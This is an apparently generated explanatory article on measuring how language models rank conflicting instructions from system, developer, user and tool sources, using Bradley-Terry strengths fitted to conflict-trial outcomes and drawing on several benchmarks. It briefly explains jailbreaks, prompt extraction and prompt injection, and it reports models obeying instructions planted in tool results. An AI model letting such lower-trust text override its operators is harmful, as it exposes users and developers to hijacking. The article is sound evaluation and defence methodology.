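# Inferring instruction priority from conflict outcomes with latent-strength models

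## What a conflict test measures and what a latent strength is

A large language model receives a single input that may contain instructions from the company that trained it, the business that built the application, the user, and any web page or file the model opens. These instructions are usually compatible, but when two of them conflict, the reply can follow only one. *Instruction priority* is the pattern, if there is one, in which source's instruction prevails. Researchers study it by giving a model many prompts that contain a conflict and counting the outcomes. To turn the counts into a ranking, they can fit a statistical model that gives each source a single number, its latent strength, and uses those numbers to predict how often one source prevails over another.

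### The sources and their stated order

Suppose a model must write out a customer's account data as a list of named fields. The system message includes the line "Name every field in camelCase", and the user's message includes the line "Name every field in kebab-case". No reply can obey both lines, because the same field would be `accountId` in camelCase and `account-id` in kebab-case. The task has to call for at least one two-word name, since a one-word name such as `id` is the same in both styles. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) includes this conflict in a larger one, in which five lines ask for five naming styles.

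OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, sorts messages into four *sources* according to who writes them. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the end user, and tool messages from a program, such as a search engine, whose output goes back to the model. Other studies use the labels differently. In *IHEval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) have the application's developer write the system messages, include no separate developer level, and place the conversation history between the user and the tools. Laddha and colleagues add saved memory, which is notes an agent kept from an earlier session. Anyone who compares two published rankings has to check first that "system" refers to the same author in both.

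The order for which the company trains is system, developer, user, tool, according to OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026). Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, the research paper behind that announcement, write the policy as a procedure. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible replies, and let $C_i$ be the replies that the instructions of the $i$-th source allow, counting from the top. Then, going down the list,

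$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some reply lies in both sets,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the field-name example, the system instruction allows only camelCase and the user's instruction allows only kebab-case. No reply can satisfy both, so the user's instruction is dropped. If the user had instead asked for the fields in alphabetical order, the request would have stood, because a camelCase reply can also be alphabetical. Under this policy, a lower-priority source loses only where it conflicts with a higher-priority one, so a prompt without a conflict gives no information about the priority order.

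Tool messages rank fourth, but OpenAI gives them no authority by default, so a model should ignore an instruction inside a web page unless a higher instruction has delegated authority to it. When two messages at the same level conflict, the later one supersedes the earlier, so order is meant to matter there.

Developers want such an order mainly for security. In a jailbreak, a user persuades the model to break a safety rule. In prompt extraction, a user gets it to reveal confidential system text. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in a web page or e-mail that a model later opens with a tool. In each case, text from a less trusted source overrides text from a more trusted one. Developers also need the order for ordinary products to work. In an example from OpenAI, a developer tells a mathematics tutor to help without giving away the answer, and the pupil writes "Just give me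 the answer pretty please." The product works only if the model still follows the developer's instruction.

The order is a target, so the order a given model follows in practice has to be measured. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the Spec is not a claim that the models already behave as it describes. In the five-line trial that Laddha and colleagues print, the small open model Qwen3-8B named the fields as instructed in a tool result.

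### From replies to win rates

A *conflict trial* is a prompt containing two or more instructions that no single reply can satisfy together. The reply may follow the system's instruction or the user's, mix the two, use a third naming style, refuse, or break off halfway. A *decided reply* follows exactly one of the conflicting instructions, and a source's *win rate* against another source is its share of the decided replies between them. If the system wins 154 of 200 decided replies against the user, its win rate is 0.77 and the user's is 0.23. The two rates always add up to one.

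Analysts have to rely almost entirely on these outcomes, because models rarely comment on the choice. Laddha and colleagues searched the replies of 14 open-weight models for phrases that flagged the conflict or hedged, and found them in at most 2.92% of decided replies to two-way conflicts.

Benchmark scores often aren't win rates. In IHEval, Zhang and colleagues grade how well a reply carries out the higher-priority instruction. If that instruction is to extract the verbs from a text, the grade is the overlap between the model's list and the correct one. GPT-4o averaged 91.9 points when a single user message contained everything and nothing conflicted, and 70.0 when a lower-priority source interfered. Some replies behind the drop obeyed the lower-priority source, some tried to obey both, and some did the task badly, so the drop can't be converted into a win rate.

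The counts below are invented. They represent the results of a single model that answered conflict trials until each of the six pairs of sources had 200 decided replies.

| Conflict (invented data) | Higher source wins | Lower source wins | Win rate of higher source |
|---|---|---|---|
| System against developer | 129 | 71 | 64.5% |
| System against user | 154 | 46 | 77.0% |
| System against tool | 180 | 20 | 90.0% |
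| Developer against user | 129 | 71 | 64.5% |
| Developer against tool | 166 | 34 | 83.0% |
| User against tool | 146 | 54 | 73.0% |

Each source wins a majority of replies against every source below it in OpenAI's order. The invented model still falls far short of the policy, under which the higher source would win all 200 replies in each row. For example, the tool wins 20 replies even against the system.

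### What a latent strength is, and why anyone fits one

A *latent strength* is an unobserved number that an analyst assigns to each source so that the differences between the numbers predict the win rates. The most common model is Bradley-Terry, in which the probability of winning rises with the difference in strength along an S-shaped curve. Strengths of 2.2 for the system, 1.6 for the developer, 1.0 for the user and 0 for the tool reproduce every row of the invented table to within one reply.

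The method has other uses. *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering* (2026) uses it to rank whole language models from head-to-head comparisons of their answers. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) applies it to sounds, and describes both Bradley-Terry and the related Thurstone model as giving each sound an underlying "true score" on a scale such as loudness or quality. Using that phrase for instructions is risky. A loudness score may track a sound's physical intensity, but the developer's 1.6 is part of an analyst's description of the outcomes, and the language model may not contain any quantity that corresponds to it.

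One reason to fit a model is that it summarizes the rates with fewer numbers. With $k$ sources there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, each with its own rate, but only $k-1$ strengths to estimate, since one source can serve as the zero point. With four sources, the six rates are easy enough to read directly, and the model only reduces them to three strengths, but the difference grows quickly as sources are added. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) has five levels and hence ten pairs, and its test suite needs about 1,750 instances, including controls, to cover them all. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind IHEval) goes up to twelve levels, where a full table would have sixty-six rates against eleven strengths.

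A fitted model also predicts pairs that nobody tested. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), by McCauley, Kan and Martin, has one track for system against user and one for user against tool, but no separate track for system against tool. A Bradley-Terry model can predict a missing pair like this by multiplying the odds for the other two pairs, which is equivalent to adding their differences in strength. In the invented table, the system beats the developer at odds of 129 to 71, or about 1.82, and the developer beats the user at the same odds. The product is 3.30, which predicts that the system beats the user 153 or 154 times in 200, and the table shows 154 wins.

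Perhaps the best reason to make that prediction is that it can be checked against results, whereas a raw table contains no prediction to check. Guo and colleagues report how often GPT-5-Mini, before their extra training, upheld the higher-priority instruction in three evaluations: 86% for system against developer, 83% for developer against user, and 84% for system against user. If these were win rates, multiplying the odds would predict about 97% for system against user, and the 13-point miss would be a reason to doubt that one set of strengths describes the model. But they are pass rates from three separate evaluations, and the one for system against user may contain harder conflicts, so the gap is only a hint.

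### An order, a scale or a rule

A reader can take a line such as "system 2.2, developer 1.6, user 1.0, tool 0" as an order of win rates, a scale with meaningful distances, or a rule the model learned in training, and each interpretation needs different evidence.

The order is the most modest of them. It means that in these trials each source beat the ones below it more often than not, which the invented table shows without any fitting. But real conflicts vary in subject and phrasing, and a source may do well in some and badly in others. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) summarises a result that Siththaranjan and colleagues proved for this case. When outcomes depend on a context the analyst does not observe, a Bradley-Terry fit to evenly sampled pairs ranks the items by their average probability of winning. This determines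 the order of the strengths but not their sizes. In the invented table, the averages over each source's three opponents are 77% for the system, 61% for the developer, 44% for the user and 18% for the tool.

If the strengths are read as a scale, the distances between them matter. The developer is 0.6 below the system, the user is 0.6 below the developer, and the tool is 1.0 below the user. The distances also have to add up, so the total of 1.2 between system and user must give the right rate for conflicts between those two. OpenAI's policy contains no such distances. Zhang and colleagues likewise treat only the order as meaningful in their many-level prompts, where each instruction carries a privilege number. An instruction numbered 82 overrides one numbered 61, and so would one numbered 62. Yet they found that current models react to the exact numbers even when the order stays fixed. If distances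 between sources exist, they describe how a model behaves, and an analyst has to estimate them from its replies.

Win counts alone are not enough to establish that a model learned the rule "system before developer before user before tool" and applies it, even though OpenAI trains for this order. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. Suppose a model merely tended to follow whichever instruction came earlier in the prompt. In a typical conversation, the system message comes first, followed by the developer's message, the user's request and the tool's output. The model's habit could therefore produce the invented table exactly, even if the source of each instruction had no effect on which one it followed.

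### Identifiable quantities

Statisticians would describe the trouble with the habit and the rule as a failure of identification. A quantity is *identifiable* if only one value of it could have produced the true probabilities behind the data, however many trials anyone runs. The smallest counterexample takes two lines:

Observed: $a + b = 10$.
Possible: $a = 3,\ b = 7$, or equally $a = 8,\ b = 2$.

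Observing the sum of two numbers repeatedly does not reveal either number without some other information. More trials do reduce chance error, though. With 200 independent decided replies, a win rate of 64.5% has a 95% margin of error of about seven points either way, and with 20,000 the margin falls below one point.

Conflict outcomes can't determine the absolute level of the latent strengths, but this is harmless. Adding 5 to all four strengths leaves every difference between them, and therefore every predicted rate, unchanged, so an analyst can set the tool's strength to 0 and estimate only the other three. Failing to separate source from position is a serious problem. If the system line always comes first, its win rate reflects the effect of its source plus the effect of its position, and the analyst observes only their sum.

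## Choosing the conflicts and scoring the replies

Before fitting a model, an analyst has to choose which sources to set against each other and how to score each reply, as a win for one source or as no win. Collecting more replies can't make up for poorly chosen conflicts or a poor scoring rule.

### Which pairs to run

It helps to draw the design as a *comparison graph*, with a point for each source and a line between any two sources that meet in a conflict trial. At a minimum, a path along the lines must link every pair of points. If an analyst tests only system against developer and user against tool, they can't tell from the results whether the developer outranks the user, because raising the strengths of system and developer by the same amount would leave both predicted win rates unchanged.

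A connected graph is enough to estimate strengths, but not always enough to test the model. Three sources in a chain, with system against user and user against tool, give two win rates. Once the tool's strength is set at 0, Bradley-Terry has two free strengths, so it can match both rates exactly. In the invented table, the user beats the tool 146 times to 54, so the user's strength is ln(146/54), or 0.99. The system beats the user 154 times to 46, which adds 1.21 and puts the system at 2.20. If the user had instead won 90% of decided replies against the system, and the tool 80% against the user, the model would have fit just as well with the order reversed. Because it can fit any results from these two conflicts, they can't test whether the three sources have an order.

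The chain predicts that the system beats the tool in 90% of decided replies. A second model could have the same two rates but follow the tool over the system 60% of the time. For this model, the system usually beats the user, the user beats the tool, and the tool beats the system, so no single order fits all three results. An analyst who ran only the chain would report identical strengths for both models.

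Running the third pair closes the loop and makes a test possible. If $p_{AB}$ is the rate at which A beats B, then under Bradley-Terry the logits around any closed loop add up to zero:

$$\text{logit}\,p_{SU} + \text{logit}\,p_{UT} + \text{logit}\,p_{TS} = 0.$$

In the invented table, the three terms are 1.21, 0.99 and −2.20, which sum to 0. For the second model, the last term is +0.41 instead, so the sum is 2.61.

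A connected design with $k$ sources and $m$ tested pairs leaves $m-(k-1)$ rates for testing the model, one for each independent loop in the graph. With four sources, testing all six pairs leaves three such rates, while testing only three pairs that connect all the sources leaves none, whether the pairs form a chain or a star in which the system meets each of the others. A fourth pair adds one test, but that test may not involve every source. If the fourth pair completes a triangle among system, developer and user, the tool is still compared with only one other source, so its strength can be set to match whatever rate is observed for that pair.

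Running all the pairs does not have to reduce precision. If the budget is 1,200 decided replies, Bradley-Terry holds and every win rate is near one half, six pairs with 200 replies each estimate the difference between neighbouring sources as precisely as a three-pair chain with 400 each. For the difference between the two ends of the chain, the variance is three times smaller with six pairs, because the chain's estimate is the sum of three differences, each with its own error.

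### What two published benchmarks compare

The two tracks of *IH-Benchmark* form exactly the chain described above, so they leave no spare rate for testing. IHEval comes closer to a testable design. Of its nine tasks, six set the system against the user and two set the user against a tool. The ninth sets formatting rules in the system message against an earlier turn of the conversation, and a variant sets the user's current message against that earlier turn. On the graph, the system, user and conversation history form a triangle, and one line connects the tool to the user.

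The triangle allows one test in principle, but the scores aren't suited to it. They are grades rather than win rates, and the "history" in these conflicts combines an earlier request with an earlier reply that already broke the system's rule. The most striking fall came when the current user message conflicted with the system as well as the earlier turn. The average grade across six models dropped from 59.5 with the earlier turn alone to 17.7 with both, so the lower score doesn't measure a conflict between a pair.

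Both benchmarks also vary the kind of instruction along with its source. In *IH-Benchmark*, limits on permitted topics appear only in the system-user track, and attempts to derail the user's task appear only in the user-tool track. The 32 model configurations passed an average of 84.6% of the first track and 69.6% of the second. This 15-point gap can't be attributed to the sources alone, because within the user-tool track the average ranged from 49.8% for requirements on the form of the answer to 80.3% for limits on disclosing information. If different pairs of sources carry different kinds of instruction, a loop can fail to close for reasons unrelated to who gave the instruction.

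*IH-Benchmark* provides outside figures for closed models by track. GPT 5.4 passed 98.3% of system-user conflicts and 97.2% of user-tool conflicts, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 93.1% and 100%. But these pass rates don't always show which instruction won. In the user-tool track, a reply passes if it doesn't follow the instruction planted in the tool's output. In some scenarios the model could have followed that instruction and also finished the user's task, so those prompts aren't strictly conflict trials. In the hardest version of the system-user track, a reply must keep the system's rule and also give a refusal scripted in the system message. DeepSeek V3.1's pass rate fell from 88.6% to 41.1% when this refusal was required, which doesn't show that user instructions began to win.

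### The design of WhoWins

WhoWins, a benchmark by Laddha and colleagues, has the fullest design so far, judging by their own comparison with six earlier studies. Its five sources are an operator's policy, a repository's configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved memory note. The first two share the system message, or the developer message in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. The study runs conflicts between all ten pairs of sources, which leaves six rates for testing the model after fitting, and among three and five sources.

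There are 1,080 scenarios. In four of the five task types, five instructions specify different values of a single property: which tool to call first, where to write a file, how to format the output, or in which order to take three steps. The fifth type, whether to carry out a restricted action, has only two options. Because the instructions in each scenario conflict over only one property, a program can score the reply without another language model as judge. Claude Opus 5 agents generated the scenarios, and the researchers reviewed each batch.

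Conflicting instructions have to be chosen carefully so that no reply can satisfy both. "Return JSON" and "return YAML" don't meet this requirement, because valid JSON is also valid YAML. (One such scenario did get into the collection, and the program tests for JSON first so that it doesn't label JSON replies as YAML.) The options also have to be about equally sensible. If the task is to find out what changed in a file and one of the tools is named `read_diff`, a model may choose it because it suits the task, and the choice then gives no information about how the model ranks the sources. The authoring guide recommends destinations with meaningless names, such as `/scratch/a` and `/scratch/b`.

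A model may favor one option by habit even when the choice is meaningless, so Laddha and colleagues assign the options so that each source requests each one equally often, to within one trial. Suppose a model picks camelCase over kebab-case 70% of the time, regardless of the source. If the system always requests camelCase, its win rate is 70%. If it requests camelCase in half the trials and kebab-case in the other half, it wins 70% of the first half and 30% of the second, so its overall win rate is the correct 50%.

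The 14 open-weight models have 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. Twelve are from the Qwen families and ran both with and without written reasoning before the answer. The other two, the gpt-oss models, always reason, so there are 26 combinations of model and setting. Seven experiments produced 1,887,356 scored replies. The researchers left out hosted models because they come with system prompts and input processing that users can't see.

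Each pair of sources appears in 108 scenarios, and each model answers each trial three times, so a model's rate for one pair rests on at most 324 replies. Because answers to the same prompt are not independent, Laddha and colleagues compute their margins of error by resampling whole scenarios. Qwen3-14B without reasoning followed the user's line over the tool's in 52.6% of decided replies. The 95% interval runs from 42.5% to 63.1%, nearly twice as wide as 324 independent replies would give.

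In six of the ten pairs, a line in the system message conflicts with a line from the user, a tool or memory. In this experiment, the system-message line always comes first in these pairs, so its win rate mixes the effects of source and position.

### Replies without a winner

Many replies are undecided. In the field-name conflict, the model may use a style that neither line requested, supply the data in both styles, or ask the user to choose. Laddha and colleagues discard a reply as unusable if the length limit cut it off or their software couldn't read it. All other replies are *usable*, including undecided ones.

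Studies differ in how they score refusals and other undecided replies. IHEval marks down a translation system that refuses to answer. In *IH-Benchmark*, the same refusal can pass if the higher-priority instruction was a prohibition, although an empty reply always fails. Most WhoWins tasks count a refusal as undecided and exclude it from the win rate. Zhang and colleagues also mark down clarifying questions, arguing that asking one treats the user's request as equal to the developer's command. That makes sense for testing whether a model follows a stated priority order, but a clarifying question is better treated as no answer when estimating which source the model favours.

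Scoring replies only as successes or failures can even credit a win to the wrong source. In one IHEval task, the system message tells the model to list all the verbs in the user's message, which contains a request to translate a passage into Spanish. The correct list includes the verbs in that request. About 52% of the errors were translations, which are wins for the user. In another 32.5%, the model listed verbs but missed those in the translation request, so the system's instruction prevailed even though the model carried it out poorly. A further 11% were lists of verbs in Spanish, which partly follow both instructions.

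A planted instruction also has to reach the model. In the agent scenarios of *IH-Benchmark*, the model chooses which tools to call, and it called the one containing the conflicting text in 98.3% of evaluations. In the rest, it never saw that text, so those cases are not evidence that it resisted the instruction.

Dropping the undecided replies can greatly change a result. Laddha and colleagues report how often models followed an operator line (either of the two in the system or developer message) over a later line, both as a share of decided replies and as a share of all usable replies. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of usable replies that were decided, and the rest of the table can be calculated from that.

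| Model | Followed operator line | Followed later line | Undecided | Operator's share of decided replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 34.57% | 20.4% | 45.1% | 62.94% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.03% | 16.4% | 32.6% | 75.73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, no reasoning | 35.39% | 49.9% | 14.7% | 41.50% |

As a share of decided replies, gpt-oss-20b follows its operator far more often than Qwen3.5-27B does, but the two are almost level as a share of all usable replies. The first column shows how often a company's policy will hold, which for gpt-oss-20b is about one reply in three. The last column shows which source a model favours when it does choose: gpt-oss-20b favours the operator, by about 35 replies to 20, while Qwen3.5-27B favours the later line. The smaller gpt-oss model often follows neither, and gpt-oss models frequently ask a question when they should act.

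The last column would also describe the undecided trials if the model, when forced to choose, would split them as it split the others. There is no particular reason to expect that, since a model might ask questions mostly when it was leaning towards the operator, or mostly when it was leaning against it. For gpt-oss-20b, the operator's win rate would be 34.6% if every undecided reply had gone against the operator and 79.6% if every one had gone in its favor, so the data don't settle whether the operator would have a majority. For gpt-oss-120b, the range is 51.0% to 83.6%, which stays above one half, though the lower end has a margin of error of about three points.

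An analyst can also keep undecided replies in the fitted model by adding a term for ties. Laddha and colleagues use a separate "no winner" outcome when they forecast larger conflicts. Whatever the method, the analyst needs to report the number of undecided replies. The invented table omits it, so a reader can't tell whether the 200 decided replies for each pair took 210 trials or 400.

### The solo control

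Suppose the model follows the user's instruction over the tool's in most decided replies. It may rank users above tools, or it may tend to overlook instructions in tool results even when nothing conflicts with them. A *solo control* helps separate these explanations. The researcher sends each instruction without a conflicting one, from the same source and in the same layout, and counts how often the model follows it.

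Laddha and colleagues used solo trials for this control. These make up 9,840 of the 12,840 trials for each model and setting in the experiment that contains their pairs. They found that models carried out a user line 0.07 to 25.44 percentage points more often than the same line in a tool result. The difference was statistically significant at the 95% level in 23 of the 26 combinations.

A gap like this produces wins without any ranking. Suppose a model acts on a lone user line with probability $u = 0.95$ and on a lone tool line with probability $t = 0.75$. In a conflict trial, assume that it notices each line independently at these same rates, and that when it notices both it flips a fair coin. There are four cases:

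- It notices only the user's line, with probability $0.95 \times 0.25 = 0.2375$, and the user wins.
- It notices only the tool's line, with probability $0.05 \times 0.75 = 0.0375$, and the tool wins.
- It notices both, with probability $0.95 \times 0.75 = 0.7125$, and each source wins half the time.
- It notices neither, with probability $0.05 \times 0.25 = 0.0125$, and the reply is undecided.

The user wins 0.2375 + 0.35625, or 0.594 of all trials, and 0.9875 of trials are decided, so the user's win rate is

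$$\frac{u(1-t/2)}{u+t-ut} = \frac{0.59375}{0.9875} \approx 0.60.$$

This model has no preference between the sources, yet Bradley-Terry would place the user 0.41 above the tool. The result depends on the solo rates themselves as well as the gap between them. Solo rates of 95% and 70% give a win rate of about 63%, while rates of 50% and 25%, which have the same gap, give 70%.

The calculation can also run backwards. In the invented table, the user beats the tool in 73% of decided replies. If the solo rates were again 95% and 75%, the coin would have to favour the user with probability 0.68. The difference in strength would then be about 0.75 instead of 0.99, and overlooked tool lines would account for the gap between those two figures.

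The independence assumption hardly matters here. With a fair coin, the win rate would be 60.5% if the model noticed the tool's line only in trials where it also noticed the user's, and 60.0% if the overlap were as small as the two rates allow. The assumption that a rival line leaves the solo rates unchanged is more serious, because a second line on the same subject might make the model more or less likely to notice the first, and solo trials can't reveal either effect.

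There is also a case for leaving the gap uncorrected. OpenAI gives tool results no authority by default, so a model that ignores a lone instruction in one may be doing what its developer wants. Someone judging whether an application is safe from planted instructions can reasonably count this as part of the protection. But a single win rate doesn't distinguish this behavior from preferring the user's instruction when the model would follow either one alone.

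Zhang and colleagues used other controls without a conflict. They put all the instructions into a single user message to measure how well a model does the task itself, and then spread compatible instructions over several sources. On tasks that required reading a web page through a tool, LLaMA-3.1-70B scored 89.0 with the single message and 2.2 when the page contained a conflicting instruction. Most of this drop came from having to work through a tool rather than from following the page's instruction, since the model scored only 20.3 when the page contained no instruction at all.

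## Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to conflict counts

Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley-Terry model in 1929 for round-robin tournaments and called the strengths *Spielstärken*, or playing strengths (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, for whom the model is named, proposed it independently in 1952.

### The model and its likelihood

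If $u_i$ is the strength of source $i$, then the probability that its instruction wins a decided reply against source $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}.$$

Equal strengths give a probability of one half. Taking the logit of both sides leaves $u_i-u_j$, so differences in strength add along a chain of sources.

The usual way to estimate the strengths is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed counts most probable. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of decided replies in which source $i$ beat source $j$. If the replies are independent, the logarithm of the likelihood is

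$$\ell(u) = \sum_{i<j}\left[\,w_{ij}\ln P(i \text{ beats } j) + w_{ji}\ln P(j \text{ beats } i)\,\right].$$

In the invented table, the row for system against user contributes $154\ln p + 46\ln(1-p)$ to the log-likelihood, which is largest at $p = 0.77$. If every row had its own $p$, the best values would be the six observed rates. But the model has only three free strengths to fit all six rows, so it generally can't match every rate exactly.

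The Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression, so ordinary statistical software can fit it. Each decided reply becomes one row of data, with a column for every source. A source's column holds 1 if that source is named first in the conflict, −1 if it is named second, and 0 if it took no part. The outcome is 1 if the first source won.

| Decided reply | System | Developer | User | Tool | Outcome |
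|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System against user, system wins | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Developer against tool, tool wins | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The regression coefficients are the strengths. The regression must have no intercept, because an intercept would give an advantage to whichever source the analyst happened to name first. (If the analyst always names the source whose instruction came first in the prompt, the intercept becomes an estimate of the position effect.)

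The four source columns sum to zero in every row, so adding a constant to every strength doesn't change any predicted rate, as noted earlier. The regression therefore can't estimate all four coefficients. The analyst can either set one source's strength to 0 by deleting its column or make the strengths sum to 0. Here the user's strength is set to 0.

### Fitting the invented table

At the maximum, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each strength is zero. For source $i$, that derivative is the number of wins it actually had minus the number the model expects:

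$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_i} = \sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij} - \sum_{j\neq i} (w_{ij}+w_{ji})\,P(i \text{ beats } j).$$

The fitted strengths are those that make each source's expected number of wins equal its observed number. In the invented table, each source took part in 600 decided replies. The system won 463, the developer 366, the user 263 and the tool 108.

The fit starts with all four strengths at 0, which gives every source an expected 300 wins. The system is 163 wins above that, the developer 66 above, the user 37 below and the tool 192 below. Near a win rate of one half, each unit of difference in strength adds about 0.25 to the rate, or 50 wins in 200 replies. Because the four sources all meet equally often, a source gains about 200 wins for each unit by which its strength exceeds the average. Dividing the surpluses and deficits by 200 gives first estimates of 0.815, 0.33, −0.185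 and −0.96, and adding 0.185 to all of them puts the user at 0.

The curve flattens as the probability moves away from one half, so these estimates are too close together. They give the system 441 expected wins, still 22 fewer than observed. Repeating the correction with the new slopes (Newton's method) makes the estimates converge quickly.

| Round | System | Developer | User | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
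| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0 | −0.78 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 0.59 | 0 | −0.97 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.99 |

Further rounds don't change the second decimal place. Apart from rounding, these strengths equal the earlier ones for the same table (2.2, 1.6, 1.0 and 0) minus 1, which puts the user at 0.

| Conflict (invented data) | Difference in strength | Predicted win rate | Observed win rate |
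|---|---|---|---|
| System against developer | 0.60 | 64.6% | 64.5% |
| System against user | 1.20 | 76.9% | 77.0% |
| System against tool | 2.19 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Developer against user | 0.60 | 64.6% | 64.5% |
| Developer against tool | 1.59 | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| User against tool | 0.99 | 72.9% | 73.0% |

A strength difference of 0.6 gives odds of $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.82 to 1, which is a win rate of about 65%. The same difference changes the win rate less when that rate is near 0% or 100%. A source that wins 90% of its conflicts would win about 94% with another 0.6 of strength.

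The close match comes from the way the table was invented, and real counts will rarely fit so well. An analyst cannot detect a bad fit from the strengths alone, because with equal numbers of replies per pair they depend only on the four totals. If the system beat the developer 149 times instead of 129, the developer beat the user 149 times instead of 129, and the system beat the user 134 times instead of 154, every source's total and fitted strength would stay the same, but three of the predicted counts would be wrong by 20 replies. To detect the misfit, an analyst has to compare predicted with observed rates.

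In one sense, the model assumes as little as possible beyond those totals. Fang and colleagues cite a proof that, among all sets of pairwise probabilities with the same average scores, Bradley-Terry has the greatest total entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcomes are. That makes it a reasonable starting point, but it isn't evidence that a language model's responses to conflicting instructions follow Bradley-Terry.

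### When no finite estimate exists

Maximum likelihood sometimes has no single finite solution. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that it has one exactly when, for every division of the sources into two groups, at least one source in each group has beaten a source in the other. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) restate this condition in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*. If an arrow points from each source to every source it has beaten at least once, there must be a path along the arrows from any source to any other.

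The condition can fail in two ways. If the comparison graph is disconnected, infinitely many sets of finite strengths fit the counts equally well. If the graph is connected but one source never loses, the likelihood keeps rising as that source's strength grows, so no finite strength maximizes it.

The same can happen to a group of sources. Suppose the system and developer beat each other about equally often, as do the user and tool, but the system and developer never lose to the user or tool. The gap between the two groups then has no finite estimate, even though each source has both wins and losses. Wu and colleagues suggest analysing such groups separately. A single perfect row, however, doesn't prevent finite estimates if the arrows still connect the sources. If the system beat the tool 200 times out of 200 but lost some replies to the user, who in turn lost some to the tool, every strength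 would be finite.

Infinite estimates matter in practice for instruction priority because developers are aiming for behavior that produces them. Under OpenAI's policy, the system should win every conflict with the user, but any finite difference in strength implies that it will sometimes lose. A difference of 5, for example, predicts a loss in about 1 reply in 150. A source with absolute priority would need infinite strength, and a language model that followed the whole order perfectly would need an infinite gap at each step, so its strengths could show the order of the sources but not the distances between them.

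A perfect record in a finite sample doesn't establish absolute priority. With 200 wins in 200 independent replies, a true loss rate of 1.5% would still produce no losses about one time in twenty. An analyst can therefore report with 95% confidence that the difference in strength is at least about 4.2. This bound is more informative than an infinite estimate and requires no further assumptions about the strengths.

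### What penalties and priors assume

To get a finite estimate, the analyst has to add information that the counts don't contain, for example by penalising the likelihood. A *ridge* penalty subtracts an amount proportional to the sum of the squared strengths from the log-likelihood, so the fit favours extreme values only if they improve the log-likelihood by more than the penalty they add. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, describes two other methods for a player who wins every match, Mease's penalty and Firth's bias correction. For two sources, Firth's correction amounts to adding half a win to each side before taking the log odds.

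A Bayesian analysis includes the extra information as a prior distribution. Mattos and Ramos (2021), in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*, give each strength a normal prior with mean 0 and a standard deviation that reflects how far apart the analyst expects the strengths to be. A small standard deviation means the sources are assumed to be nearly equal, while a large one allows win rates close to 0 or 1. Given the data and this prior, the most probable strengths are the same ones that a ridge penalty gives, so using a ridge penalty implies the same assumption even if the analyst doesn't state it.

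When a source has never lost, the estimate depends largely on the method chosen. The table below shows the result of each method for two sources, one of which won all 200 replies.

| Method | Estimated difference | Predicted losses in the next 200 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | 0 |
| Firth's correction | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 1 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 3 | 6.3 | 0.35 |
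| Normal prior, standard deviation 10 | 8.5 | 0.04 |

Every row uses the same data, but the predicted number of losses differs by a factor of about 50 between the narrowest prior and the widest. That difference matters to someone deciding whether to let an agent read untrusted web pages. In the full invented table, where every source loses many replies, the prior with standard deviation 1 moves the strengths by only about 0.01.

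A normal prior centred on 0 also treats the sources as interchangeable before the analyst sees any data, which is an odd assumption about a model trained to favour the system message. Building the intended order into the prior would be worse, because the analyst is trying to find out whether that training worked. It is probably best to keep the neutral prior, repeat the fit with at least two different prior standard deviations, and report only the conclusions that hold in every fit. If the size of a large gap changes between fits, the analyst can still report the lower limit from the raw counts.

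### Adding undecided replies

The basic model uses only decided replies. Two old extensions, both of which Cattelan reviews, add a third outcome for ties, and an undecided reply can take that place. Davidson's version, from 1970, gives it the probability

$$P(\text{undecided}) = \frac{e^{\nu+(u_i+u_j)/2}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}+e^{\nu+(u_i+u_j)/2}},$$

where $\nu$ sets how common undecided replies are overall. If $\nu$ is 0 and the strengths are equal, each of the three outcomes has a probability of one third. Among decided replies, the odds are still $e^{u_i-u_j}$, as in the basic model.

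Rao and Kupper's 1967 version instead uses a threshold $\tau$, the margin by which a source must beat its rival to win. Source $i$ wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-(u_i-u_j-\tau)})$, and swapping $i$ and $j$ gives the probability that source $j$ wins. The remaining replies are undecided because the contest was too close.

The two versions can give different strengths. As reported earlier, gpt-oss-20b followed its operator's line in 34.6% of usable replies and the later line in 20.4%, and the other 45.1% were undecided. If those figures came from a single pair of sources, Davidson's model would put the operator's strength 0.53 above the other source's, and Rao and Kupper's would put it 0.36 above. Both models reproduce the three percentages exactly, so data from one pair can't show which is right.

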